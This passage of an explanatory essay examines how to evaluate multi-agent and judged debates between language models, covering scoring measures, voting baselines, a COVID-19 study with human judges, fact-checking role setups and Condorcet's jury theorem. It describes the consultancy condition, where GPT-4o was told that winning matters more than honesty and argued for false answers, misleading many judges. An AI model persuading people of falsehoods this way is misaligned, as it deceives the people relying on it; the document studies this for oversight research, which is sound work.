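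The Brier score also depends on how common true claims are. If 11% of the claims are true, giving each one a probability of 0.11 earns a Brier score of about 0.10 without distinguishing true claims from false ones. Evaluators should compare a system with that strategy as well as with a coin toss. The score also requires a settled value of y, which a claim rated "half true" doesn't have.

None of these measures applies directly when the reference is a *human label distribution*, the shares of people who give each answer. That case requires a distance between distributions, such as Jensen-Shannon divergence. The earlier measures also don't distinguish correct answers reached through flawed reasoning from those reached through sound reasoning, which Keramati and colleagues give as their reason for scoring the arguments separately.

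### Five statements, before and after

The choice of measure can decide whether a debate appears to have helped. Here are made-up ratings for five statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Reference | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Before the debate, three ratings are one point off. Afterwards, four are. The order of the statements, however, is slightly better:

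| Measure | Before debate | After debate | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 20% | Before |
| Mean absolute error | 0.6 | 0.8 | Before |
| Root mean squared error | 0.77 | 0.89 | Before |
| Spearman correlation | 0.95 | 0.97 | After |

Before the debate, A and B are tied at 4, and C and E at 3, although the reference separates both pairs. The debate breaks both ties in the right order but creates a new one between C and D. Overall it improves the ranking, but it lowers four of the five ratings, and every remaining error is an underestimate.

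A researcher who wants to know which claims to check first could reasonably call this an improvement, but one who intends to publish the ratings could not. The downward shift might be easy to correct, since adding one point to every post-debate rating would reduce the mean absolute error to 0.2. But the researcher would have to estimate that correction from other statements, because fitting it to these five would use the same reference ratings to adjust the results and to test them.

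Five statements are also far too few for a difference between 0.95 and 0.97 to mean much. If the debate had put statement E at 1 instead of 2, the correlation would have dropped to 0.89. An evaluator should choose the main measure before seeing the results, because afterwards they can often find one that favours the debate.

### Measuring what changed

Comparing two averages shows the net effect of a debate, but not how many answers improved and how many got worse. Researchers can count these changes in several ways.

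One is to weight each movement by confidence. Rahman and colleagues report a "truth-aligned confidence shift", which they describe as a comparison of confidence scores weighted by correctness. A formula that fits this description treats confidence as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong:

shift = average of (signed confidence after − signed confidence before)

A judge who goes from wrong and 60% sure to right and 70% sure moves by 130 points. One who is right throughout and goes from 60% to 75% sure moves by 15. A few switches can therefore outweigh many small gains. Judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 shifted by 15.3 points towards the truth in debates and by 12.6 points away from it in consultancy. Sceptical judges shifted towards the truth in both conditions, by 14.6 points in debates and 6.9 in consultancy.

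It is simpler to count switches:

harmful switch rate = (right before, wrong after) / (right before)

beneficial switch rate = (wrong before, right after) / (wrong before)

It is easy to confuse a share of all debate sessions with a share of those that began right or wrong. Among the mainstream judges, 8.6% of all sessions went from right to wrong. The harmful switch rate was 13.4%, because it is measured over only the 64.2% of sessions that began with a right answer. By subtraction, 15.5% of all sessions went from wrong to right, which is 43.3% of those that began wrong.

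Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula that connects these rates to accuracy. If p is the share of answers that were right at the start, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × beneficial switch rate − p × harmful switch rate

For the mainstream judges this gives 15.5 − 8.6, a gain of 6.9 points. The formula also gives a break-even starting accuracy, the beneficial rate divided by the sum of the two rates, which is about 76% here. Judges who started above that level and switched at the same rates would become less accurate, because they had more right answers to lose. Better-informed judges would probably switch at different rates, so the break-even point is only a rough guide, but it is a reason not to assume that a debate that helps weak judges will help strong ones.

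For consensus debates, the corresponding measures are the consensus rate (how often debaters who initially disagree end up unanimous) and the consensus correctness rate (how often the answer they agree on is right).

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* shows why both are necessary. The researchers gave three open-weight models 1,000 multiple-choice questions. One prompt described the agents as resisting one another's opinions, and another described them as following those opinions. The second prompt raised the consensus rate from 33.8% to 76.9% but lowered the consensus correctness rate from 66.9% to 58.4%.

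Multiplying the rates gives the outcomes for questions that began in disagreement. With compliant agents, the share of these questions that ended in correct unanimity rose from 22.6% to 44.9%, and the share that ended in wrong unanimity rose from 11.2% to 32.0%.

To check whether such differences were due to luck, the researchers used a *bootstrap*. They drew 1,000 questions at random from their own set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the differences. They did this 100,000 times. The middle 95% of results ran from 37.8 to 48.2 points for the rise in the consensus rate, which is clearly large, and from 1.0 to 15.8 points for the fall in correctness, which could be small.

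If all the agents begin with the same wrong answer, neither of these rates includes the question, and the mistake appears only in overall accuracy. The prompts also changed the agents' first answers, so the agents didn't start out disagreeing on exactly the same questions in both versions.

### What to compare a debate with

A pre-debate baseline shows whether the answers improved, but not whether the discussion caused the improvement. Three agents that talk for three rounds produce nine answers, and models often do better when they can try a question several times. A fair test has to separate this benefit from the benefit of exchanging arguments.

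Many studies compare a debate with one model answering once. This shows whether the whole system is worth using, but the debate gets far more computing time. A more demanding comparison is *self-consistency*, in which one model answers several times independently and the most common answer is used. *Debate or Vote* (2025) compared debates with votes on seven benchmarks, using two small models. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's averages of the results, a five-agent debate was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single run and 74.7% for a vote over five answers.

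The vote in this comparison is especially convincing because it used the debaters' own first answers, given before any discussion. It therefore required less computation than the debate. Any consensus debate with independent first answers already provides this baseline, and an evaluator only has to save those answers.

The vote and the debate should also use the same merging rule. Suppose three agents start at 1, 3 and 5, the reference is 3, and all three answer 3 after a debate. Their average individual error falls from 1.33 to 0, but the mean of their ratings was already 3 before the debate, so the error of the mean did not change.

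The number of answers is only a rough measure of cost, because debaters also have to read one another's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many independent answers would use as many tokens, the pieces of text that models process, as a debate between K agents over T rounds:

equivalent answers = KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

Here r is the length of one answer divided by the combined length of the question and answer, and each agent reads only the others' latest messages. For three agents over three rounds, with questions about as long as the answers, r is 0.5 and the result is 9 + 6 = 15. A vote over nine answers would use as many model calls as the debate but fewer tokens.

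A debate can sometimes be compared fairly with a baseline that used a different amount of computing. If voting does at least as well as the debate with no more computing, the debate has shown no advantage over voting. Crediting the debate with a gain requires a baseline that used at least as much computing as the debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this reasoning to nine published studies. In 53 of the 123 results where a multi-agent system beat a single run, the advantage disappeared or reversed when the system was compared with repeated sampling.

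Other studies found similar results. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three benchmarks but had no advantage over a vote among nine answers. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared debate with voting at 980 matched settings. Voting equalled or beat debate at 93% of them, and debate was significantly ahead at only 0.5%. The gap was widest with small budgets and nearly closed with large ones, because reading other agents' messages took up a smaller share of a large budget.

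Two methods can have similar average scores but get different questions right. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate only slightly ahead of voting on average, with many wins and losses that cancelled out. Evaluators should therefore report how many questions each method got right that the other got wrong. If debate reliably won on some recognisable type of question, it could be worth using there even with no average advantage.

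Another baseline that evaluators easily forget is self-correction, in which each agent reconsiders its answer without seeing the others' answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested this on a set of hard arithmetic problems. The Qwen model tested was right 25.6% of the time at first, 58.8% after three rounds of debate, and 61.0% after three rounds of self-correction. Self-correction used about 5,400 tokens and the debate about 18,200.

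Theory doesn't settle whether discussion should help. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) summarises two mathematical models of debate. In one, exchanging answers can beat the initial majority under certain conditions. In the other, discussion among agents that are alike leaves the expected share of correct answers unchanged. The experiments fit the second model better, but they mostly used small models on school mathematics and knowledge tests. They don't show that voting would also match debate on contested statements, where an agent might contribute a consideration the others had missed.

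For judged debates, the natural baselines are the judge's answer before hearing any argument and the result of consultancy. Consultancy matters because debaters often have documents that the judge doesn't. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, the models could cite sources in both debate and consultancy, so access to sources alone can't explain why debate did better. Another useful comparison would be a judge who read the same sources without any arguments, which would show whether the arguments added anything.

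### Ties, abstentions and debates that never converge

Some debates end without a usable outcome, and how the evaluator handles them can change the score. Ties are the simplest case. Carro and colleagues used panels of three and seven judges, which can't tie when there are only two answers. On a five-point scale, however, three agents can give three different ratings. Kaesberg and colleagues had tied agents discuss for another round and vote again. Some of the systems that Motger and colleagues surveyed use a judge to break ties. If a tie remains, choosing at random is fair but makes the score depend partly on luck. When measuring accuracy, the evaluator can instead give the expected score, which is half a point when one of two tied answers is correct.

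Excluding failures is usually misleading. Kaesberg and colleagues also tested approval voting, in which an agent may endorse any number of answers. The agents often endorsed all of them, and 59% of debates ended without a decision. The researchers left approval voting out of their average for the voting rules. Including it lowers the average on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 51.7% to 49.5%.

Recording a deadlock as 3 on a five-point scale is no better. A 3 can never be more than two points from the reference, so a system that deadlocked on difficult statements could have a smaller error than one that reached badly wrong answers. It also makes a failure to agree look like an agreement that the evidence is balanced. Similarly, "too little information to say" is an answer only if the agents chose it, so a deadlock that the evaluator records that way is still a missing value.

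When judges deliberately abstain, results should include both *coverage*, the share of statements answered, and accuracy on those statements. Carro and colleagues calculated both for human judges by discarding answers below a chosen level of confidence. Accuracy was 61.3% with every answer included and 75.0% with only answers given with at least 85% confidence, but coverage fell to 27.6%. Out of 100 judgements, that leaves about 21 right, 7 wrong and 72 missing. Whether this is an improvement depends on what happens to the 72. It may be a good arrangement if a person checks them. But if a debate system skips them and the omissions go unreported, it shouldn't be compared with one that answered everything.

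Debates that reach the round limit without a result need their own category. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, has a separate model score the agents' agreement after each round. A statistical test then stops the debate with one of two results, "consensus" or "no consensus". If the test has produced neither result after eight rounds, the system records the debate as "capped" and returns its best available answer.

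The stopping rule worked well on school arithmetic. Debates stopped after 1.01 rounds on average, and accuracy was 97.0%, compared with 99.0% for debates that always ran for five rounds and used almost four times as many model calls. On MMLU, 99.5% of the debates hit the cap on rounds, even though the agents weren't deeply divided and their answers were right 94.2% of the time. The stopping test remained undecided because the agreement score didn't distinguish correct convergence from incorrect convergence on this material, so it would be a mistake to record those debates as disagreements.

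## Judged debates on contested facts

Early tests of judged debate mostly used questions in which the judges had no stake. Khan and colleagues, for example, had models debate about a text that the judge couldn't see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models as judges and tried a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't, but the results were mixed on other tasks.

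People often already have opinions about contested facts, a difficulty that these tests left out. Rahman and colleagues designed their COVID-19 study around this difficulty.

### Judges who have already made up their minds

The claims came from CheckCOVID, a dataset in which experts checked statements about the pandemic against journal articles and labelled them true or false. Rahman and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o screen each claim against six conditions, then reviewed the remaining claims by hand. A claim had to be realistic, with no giveaways in its style. Non-experts had to find both "true" and "false" believable, and their existing beliefs had to be likely to affect their first answer. The claim also had to contain facts verifiable in reliable sources, and it could not be vague or likely to go out of date. This left 121 claims, including one that hydroxychloroquine consistently improves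 the prognosis of patients in hospital with COVID-19 and another that flight has allowed bats to evolve protection against viruses. The claim about homemade masks also passed, although it was loosely worded.

To find judges, the researchers surveyed 650 Americans through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. They kept 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Each judge received claims related to the survey questions they had answered.

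A session took about 11 minutes. The judge first gave a verdict and a confidence rating. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and in each round the judge could question either of them. The judge then answered again and explained the decision. In consultancy, a single copy of GPT-4o argued for one side over three rounds of questions, and that side was correct about half the time.

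The models could cite web pages that the researchers had collected for each claim. Some pages supported the true version of the claim and others the false version, and the researchers often had to search unreliable sites to find pages supporting the false one. The judges couldn't read any of these pages. In a debate, the opponent might point out that a model had cited a bad source or overstated the evidence in a good one, but in consultancy the judge had to notice this unaided. The consultant's instructions included the line "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

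### What the accuracy figures mean

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after each kind of session. "Final gap" is the final percentage for debate minus that for consultancy. "Gap in change" is the change in debate minus the change in consultancy, which accounts for their different starting points.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Final gap | Gap in change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
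| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 | 10.1 | 8.3 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 | 4.7 | 2.0 |

In their abstract, Rahman and colleagues describe the 15.2 points as an improvement for mainstream judges, which readers could mistake for the gain from debate alone. Debate raised these judges' accuracy by 6.9 points, and the rest of the gap between debate and consultancy is mostly because consultancy lowered their accuracy. Sceptical judges gained 7.0 points from debate, so the two groups benefited almost equally.

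The 4.7-point gap for sceptics could easily be chance (p = 0.2). One caption in the paper gives p < 0.01 for the same gap, but a rough calculation from the number of sessions supports p = 0.2. The evidence that the two groups differ is also weak. Rahman and colleagues tested whether debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges and got an odds ratio of 1.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 2.74. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference.

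Consultancy did badly because judges followed wrong consultants about as readily as right ones. With the paper's subgroups combined, accuracy rose from about 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the correct answer and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. Mainstream judges were easier to mislead than sceptics. When they began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they abandoned it in 46 of 76 sessions, compared with 25 of 64 for sceptics. Sceptics were almost as willing as mainstream judges to abandon a wrong answer when the consultant was right (72.1% against 77.5%), so stubbornness alone does not explain the difference.

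Debate therefore did better than a consultant who was right half the time, which is a weak baseline. Judges with a consultant who was always right would have reached 84%, well above the 70.1% they reached with debate. If judges responded to arguments the same way regardless of the consultant's reliability, consultancy would match debate once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. That threshold is only approximate, because people would probably trust a more reliable consultant more. The case for debate is strongest when nobody knows how far to trust the consultant, which is the situation debate's inventors had in mind.

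Most of debate's advantage came from correct answers that judges kept. Rahman and colleagues divided the sessions by the judge's initial confidence and calculated how often right answers turned wrong and wrong answers turned right:

| Initial confidence | Right to wrong: debate | Right to wrong: consultancy | Wrong to right: debate | Wrong to right: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40% | 11.8% | 40.7% | 61.5% | 53.6% |
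| 40–70% | 20.2% | 35.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| 70–100% | 13.1% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 41.9% |

The differences in harmful switches are large and statistically significant at every level of judge confidence. The differences in beneficial switches are not significant, and the most confident judges corrected more mistakes under consultancy than under debate. Hearing an opponent seems to have protected judges from bad arguments more than it helped them recognise good ones.

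Debate also raised judges' confidence in wrong answers less than consultancy did. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a session became 20.0 points more confident in consultancy and 9.9 points more confident in debate. This fits the Brier scores, which improved with debate and worsened with consultancy. But judges remained overconfident in both conditions, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

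The comparison is probably biased towards debate, because the debate judges were a selected group who had already practised the task. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges' accuracy before the sessions was only slightly higher, so they weren't much better informed, but careful people may get more out of an argument. Comparing their debates with their own consultancy sessions would remove the effect of selection, though not of practice. The regressions also account for each person judging several claims but not for many people judging the same claim, so a few unusual claims could affect the results more than the margins of error suggest.

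A gain of about seven points in an 11-minute session, among both believers and sceptics and on claims chosen to provoke them, is still encouraging. But it is much better evidence that debate beats a coin-flip adviser than that it beats other ways of informing people.

### Climate claims and artificial judges

Rahman and colleagues first extended the method to climate change with language models as judges. They used 146 true and 37 false claims from a dataset called Climate-Fever, so always answering "true" would score about 80%. As with COVID-19, correct consultants helped the model judges and wrong ones seriously hurt their accuracy, while debate gave steadier results. When GPT-4o was the judge, its verdicts were sensitive to whether the debater with the correct answer went first. An evaluator can address this by running every debate twice, with the order reversed the second time.

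In the final version of the paper, Rahman and colleagues add human judges for climate claims and report that debate beat consultancy by 4% to 10% across COVID-19 and climate. The overall advantage on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the advantage on climate was probably smaller. Debate still seems to help on both topics, so the effect may not be peculiar to COVID-19. But both sets consist of claims that researchers could label from published evidence.

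The researchers also gave GPT-4o each human participant's age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs and asked it to judge as that person would. These *persona-based* judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters knew the persona, and 77.3% when they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the humans' 70.1%. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 70.7%.

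It is tempting to read the 78.5% as a sign that a simulated public could replace a real one. The agreement figures suggest otherwise. When Rahman and colleagues reran the claims that people had judged in debates, the persona-based judges gave the same answer as the human in 66.1% of cases. The paper compares this with 50%, the agreement expected from coin tosses, but two judges who are both usually right will agree more often than that even if their mistakes are unrelated. For accuracies of 70.1% and 78.5%, the expected agreement is:

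0.701 × 0.785 + 0.299 × 0.215 ≈ 0.61

The personas agreed with the humans they imitated only about five percentage points more often than unrelated judges of the same accuracy would have. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the humans in 67.9% of cases, compared with the 58% expected from unrelated judges. The personas made the judge more accurate and, if anything, less like the people it was imitating. It is unclear why they improved its accuracy. GPT-4o may also have learned many of the answers in training, which would help it as a judge without making it any better at evaluating arguments.

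Other AI judges have done worse. Carro and colleagues tested panels of Claude Sonnet 4 judges, which stayed close to chance even with the best voting rule. The tasks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to assume that 78.5% holds for AI judges in general.

### Several roles, one packet of evidence

In the COVID-19 study, debaters brought evidence that the judge didn't have, so a better answer could have come from either the new information or the exchange of arguments. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) removed this ambiguity by giving every procedure the same evidence.

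Pavlíček and colleagues used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. For each claim, annotators had written questions and answers based on web sources. The researchers mixed these with similar items written for other claims and gave each procedure the resulting packet, usually eight passages, with no way to search for more. The possible verdicts were "supported" (105 claims), "refuted" (105), "not enough information" (45) and "conflicting evidence" (45), so always giving the same verdict could score at most 35%.

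The simplest procedure was a single judge that read the packet and chose a verdict. A second approach asked the same judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and took the majority. The most elaborate procedure, which the researchers call a Tribunal, divides the work:

1. An advocate looks for quotations that support or refute the claim.
2. A challenger looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications, without seeing the advocate's reply.
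3. A program checks that every quotation really appears in the packet.
4. An auditor reads each quotation and decides what it establishes, without knowing which side put it forward or what it is supposed to prove.
5. The program accepts a quotation only if the auditor's reading matches the original one, and derives a verdict from the accepted quotations or abstains.

This resembles judged debate, but the two sides never answer each other, so it tests the division into roles and the checking of quotations but not rebuttal.

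| Procedure | Correct (of 300) | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 3,754 |
| Vote of five, Qwen 3.5 9B | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal alone, Qwen 3.5 9B | 164 | 17,244 |
| Judge, overruled when the Tribunal reaches a verdict, Qwen 3.5 9B | 195 | about 21,000 |
| One judge, Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 3,824 |
| One judge, Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 3,909 |

Letting the Tribunal overrule the judge raised accuracy by three points, about the same as a vote of five at a similar cost. Both gains are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the Tribunal's gain just touches zero. The Tribunal alone did worse than the single judge because it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the judge got right. When it did decide, it was right 78% of the time, slightly better than the judge's 75%.

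Some abstentions were hard to defend. One claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's economic output, and the packet contained three figures between 8.2% and 10.9%. Three of the single judges called the claim refuted, but every version of the Tribunal abstained. In one hearing, both sides had quoted the figures against the claim and the auditor had agreed, but the program rejected the finding because the claim didn't specify a year. A human checker would probably have accepted the finding anyway.

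Surprisingly, the 27-billion-parameter judge got 30 fewer claims right than the 9-billion one, because it answered "not enough information" much more often. According to one claim, two named men had thrown bacon at a mosque and received eight months in jail. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but didn't name the men. The small judge accepted the claim, which matched the dataset's label. The large judge answered "not enough information" because nothing connected these names to the event. Its answer is arguably more careful, but it counted as an error. A reference label therefore includes a decision about how much evidence is enough, even for ordinary factual claims. The prompt was also developed with the small model, which may have given that model an advantage.

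The choice of auditor affected the outcome much more than the choice of proposers. Two Tribunals with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85% to 95% of claims, even when different models proposed the quotations. Tribunals with the same proposers but auditors of different sizes agreed on only 72% to 75%. Using an auditor from another model family didn't reduce the errors the Tribunal shared with the judge it was meant to correct. If judged debates behave similarly, improving the debaters may help less than choosing a better judge. But the proposers here could only submit quotations, and debaters who can attack each other's reasoning might have more influence.

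Pavlíček and colleagues also review other recent systems in which the judge is the weak point. In *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), two models argued over AVeriTeC claims before a moderator. An untrained moderator tended to give a neutral verdict even when the evidence was decisive, and training it on artificial debates corrected this. Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues (2026) set up a courtroom-style debate with three judges from different model families and found that the judges disagreed on about half of the claims, though their samples were small. The disagreement could be useful, since the judges made different mistakes, but it also means that a debate's outcome can depend heavily on which model judges it.

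### From checkable claims to uncheckable ones

Debate improved the answers of both camps when people started from opposite beliefs about COVID-19, so one might expect it to do the same when they disagree about the minimum wage or eating meat.

Rahman and colleagues chose controversial COVID-19 claims that reliable sources could settle. When a model defended a false claim, there was usually published evidence against it, and the opposing model had an incentive to present that evidence. Irving and colleagues' hope that lies are harder to tell than to refute depends on the opponent having such evidence. For example, measurements can contradict the claim that cloth masks block as many aerosols as surgical masks. An opponent can also correct a debater who defends meat-eating by saying something false about what fish feel. But the debater may say nothing false and simply give less weight to animals'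 interests. No source in the packet contradicts that, so the opponent can't refute it with evidence as in the COVID-19 debates.

Debates can expose inconsistency as well as factual error. If a debater's principle would permit eating dogs and the debater rejects that conclusion, the opponent can point out the conflict without citing any source. This can rule out some positions, but it can't settle a dispute between two positions that are both consistent.

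Scoring is also harder without the labels, because a researcher would know only how often judges changed their answers. Mainstream judges did so in 24.1% of debate sessions and 38.3% of consultancy sessions, so a researcher who took changed answers as a sign of progress would have preferred consultancy, even though it made these judges less accurate. For a claim such as "It is wrong to eat meat", there may be no labels to prevent this mistake.

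The Tribunal experiment comes somewhat closer to testing the step, because 45 of its claims had evidence that the annotators considered conflicting. None of the Tribunals returned the right verdict on any of these, partly because they could report a conflict only if the auditor accepted quotations on both sides, which happened in just 2 of 958 verdicts. But the single judges could choose "conflicting evidence" directly, and they did poorly too. The 9-billion-parameter judge identified 7 of the 45, the 27-billion-parameter judge and Gemma identified one each, and a fourth model, Nemotron, identified none. The models were far better at identifying missing evidence. The 9-billion-parameter judge got 33 of the 45 "not enough information" claims right. The judges in the COVID-19 study could choose only "true" or "false", so they couldn't report a conflict.

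Pavlíček and colleagues also removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The procedures then gave no verdict in most cases, which suggests that their verdicts had depended mostly on the evidence. But they still decided 7% to 14% of the claims. One of these was "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals". A passage about an unrelated news story mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both proposing roles quoted it against the claim, the small auditor accepted that it identified the claim's source as a prank, and the Tribunal issued a verdict of "refuted", citing a genuine quotation. The larger auditor rejected the same quotation. A verdict with citations can therefore look well founded when the evidence has nothing to do with the question. Many of the other verdicts matched the reference label, either because a passage happened to be relevant or because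 the model remembered the answer.

The COVID-19 result does support the narrower expectation that debate may reduce disagreement about the factual part of a mixed statement. "Raising the minimum wage would do more good than harm" contains a forecast about jobs, and an opponent can show when a debater misreports what studies have found. A debate might bring two people closer on employment even if they still weigh higher pay and lost jobs differently. To find out, an evaluator would have to ask for the forecast and the overall judgement separately, before and after the debate.

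To test how much debate depends on checkable evidence, researchers could also take claims with known labels and run each debate twice, once with sources and once without. If judges improved equally in both versions, something other than the sources would be helping them, which would be more reason to expect debate to help on questions that sources can't settle. If they improved only with sources, the COVID-19 results would offer little support for using debate on such questions. Forecasts allow a stricter test, because nobody can look up the answer during the debate, but it can be checked later. Even a good result on forecasts wouldn't show whether debate helps with claims like "It is wrong to eat meat", because no later event will reveal the correct label.

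## When agreement between agents is evidence

When there is no label to score against, agreement among the agents is the most obvious sign that a debate has reached the right answer. Whether five agents that all end at "agree" on the minimum-wage statement are better evidence than one agent's opinion depends on how they came to agree. The standard account of when agreement counts as evidence is *Condorcet's jury theorem*, which the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785.

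### From agreement to truth

The theorem concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers. It needs three premises:

1. One of the answers is correct.
2. Each voter is more likely than not to choose the correct answer.
3. The votes are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

If these hold and the voters are equally good, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. Suppose five voters are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

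10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

With 25 such voters, the figure is 98%.

The size of the majority matters too. If both answers seemed equally likely before the vote, a 3–2 majority of these voters is right 70% of the time, no better than one voter, because two votes on each side cancel out. A 4–1 majority is right 93% of the time and a unanimous vote 99%, so unanimity is strong evidence under Condorcet's premises.

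Each premise can fail. If "It is wrong to eat meat" has no correct answer, no voter can be right 70% of the time, and the vote is only a count of opinions.

When independent voters choosing between two answers are each wrong more often than right, their majority is even less reliable than a single voter. Five voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further. With more than two options, a group can be reliable even if each voter is right less than half the time. If each voter chooses the correct answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, the correct answer will usually get the most votes in a large group.

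The agents also have to be competent on the particular question. A model that scores 70% on a test might be right every time on 70% of the questions and wrong every time on the rest. Five copies voting together would then still score 70%, and they would be unanimous on every question, including the ones they got wrong. The average score alone doesn't show how much a vote will help.

### Agents that share their mistakes

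Copies of one model learned from the same text, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and different models trained on similar text probably share some too. The cost is easiest to calculate for an average of ratings. The average of n independent ratings, each with variance σ², has a variance of σ²/n. If the errors of every pair of raters have a correlation of r, the variance is larger:

variance of the average = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

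Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent raters whose average would be equally precise:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five agents whose errors correlate at 0.6 provide about as much evidence as 1.5 independent agents. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.7 here. At a correlation of 0.1, the same five agents would count as about 3.6. The 0.6 is an illustration, and the real correlation will vary with the models and the questions.

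Suppose five agents are each right 70% of the time. On 60% of questions they all give the same answer, as if one agent had answered for the whole group, and on the other 40% they vote independently. The correlation between any two agents' votes is then 0.6.

| | Independent votes | Correlated votes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 84% | 75% |
| Vote is unanimous | 17% | 67% |
| Unanimous vote is right | 99% | 73% |

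Unanimity is about four times as common among the correlated agents, but it is much weaker evidence that they are right. When they all agree, they are right 73% of the time, hardly more often than one agent alone. Someone who sees only the votes could easily mistake the frequent unanimity for a sign that the system works well.

An evaluator can't detect this correlation from agreement alone, because agents agree both when they are all correct and when they all make the same mistake. To measure it, the evaluator needs questions with known answers, and the result may not hold for contested statements.

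Agents can share evidence as well as training. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), three copies of GPT-5.5 play a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert. They read the same claim and evidence and debate for two rounds whether the claim follows. The paper points out that discussion can't reveal a source that no agent received. If three agents judge the mask statement from a review that omits an important experiment, all three will miss it, whatever roles they play. They can still catch one another's misreadings of the review. In the paper's experiments, debate sometimes helped and sometimes failed.

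### Discussion as a fair game

Unlike Condorcet's voters, agents in a consensus debate talk to each other, so their final answers are not independent even if their first answers were. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, we shouldn't expect discussion to make up for this by making each agent more accurate.

Their model treats an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. For example, the belief might be a bag of ten tokens, six marked with the correct answer and four with a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a token at random and putting it back, so it has a 60% chance of being right. After each round, it adds a matching token for each answer it saw from its neighbours.

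Suppose the agent has five neighbours, and their chances of being right also average 60%. On average, three of the five new tokens will carry the correct answer. The bag goes from 6 correct tokens out of 10 to 9 out of 15, which is still 60%. In a particular debate the neighbours might all be right, which would raise the figure to 73%, or all be wrong, which would lower it to 40%. But these movements balance out. If p is the agent's probability of giving the correct answer at round t, then:

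expected p at round t, given the beliefs at round t − 1 = p at round t − 1

A process with this property is called a *martingale*. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example, since it rises and falls but the expected change is always zero.

If the martingale result holds, the agents' beliefs can become more alike while their expected accuracy stays the same. In an extreme case, five independent agents each start with a 70% chance of being right and always talk until they are unanimous. Each agent is still right 70% of the time afterwards, and so is the group, because they all give the same answer. A majority vote before the discussion would have been right 84% of the time.

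Choi and colleagues tested the prediction by tracking the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B agents over five rounds on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by about a point or less on four of them. On the other three, it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic, from 54.0% to 49.4% on arithmetic and from 77.4% to 72.9% on school mathematics problems. A fair game should produce gains as well as losses, so discussion may have done these agents some harm. The benchmark closest to a value question was HH-RLHF, a collection of people's preferences between pairs of chatbot replies, where accuracy was 46% in both the first and the last round.

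### When discussion can beat a vote

The martingale result requires a kind of symmetry, in which each agent's belief equals the average belief of its neighbours. It also assumes that agents count answers without weighing the reasons behind them. The symmetry breaks if one agent knows more than the others or makes an argument they can check.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* summarises a contrary theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025), which starts from such a case. The theorem assumes that a hidden concept, such as the right way to read a problem, governs the agents' responses, and that each agent treats the others' responses as evidence about that concept. If at least one first response (a "correct seed") fits the true concept better than it fits any false concept, discussion raises the expected accuracy in the next round. Under further conditions, the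 debate's final answer is more likely to be right than a majority vote on the first answers.

The theorem has its own independence premise, which is that once the concept is fixed, each agent's response does not depend on what the others have said. The calculation therefore counts five responses as five separate pieces of evidence. But if four agents make the same mistake because they were trained alike, the calculation counts that mistake four times, which can outweigh the correct seed.

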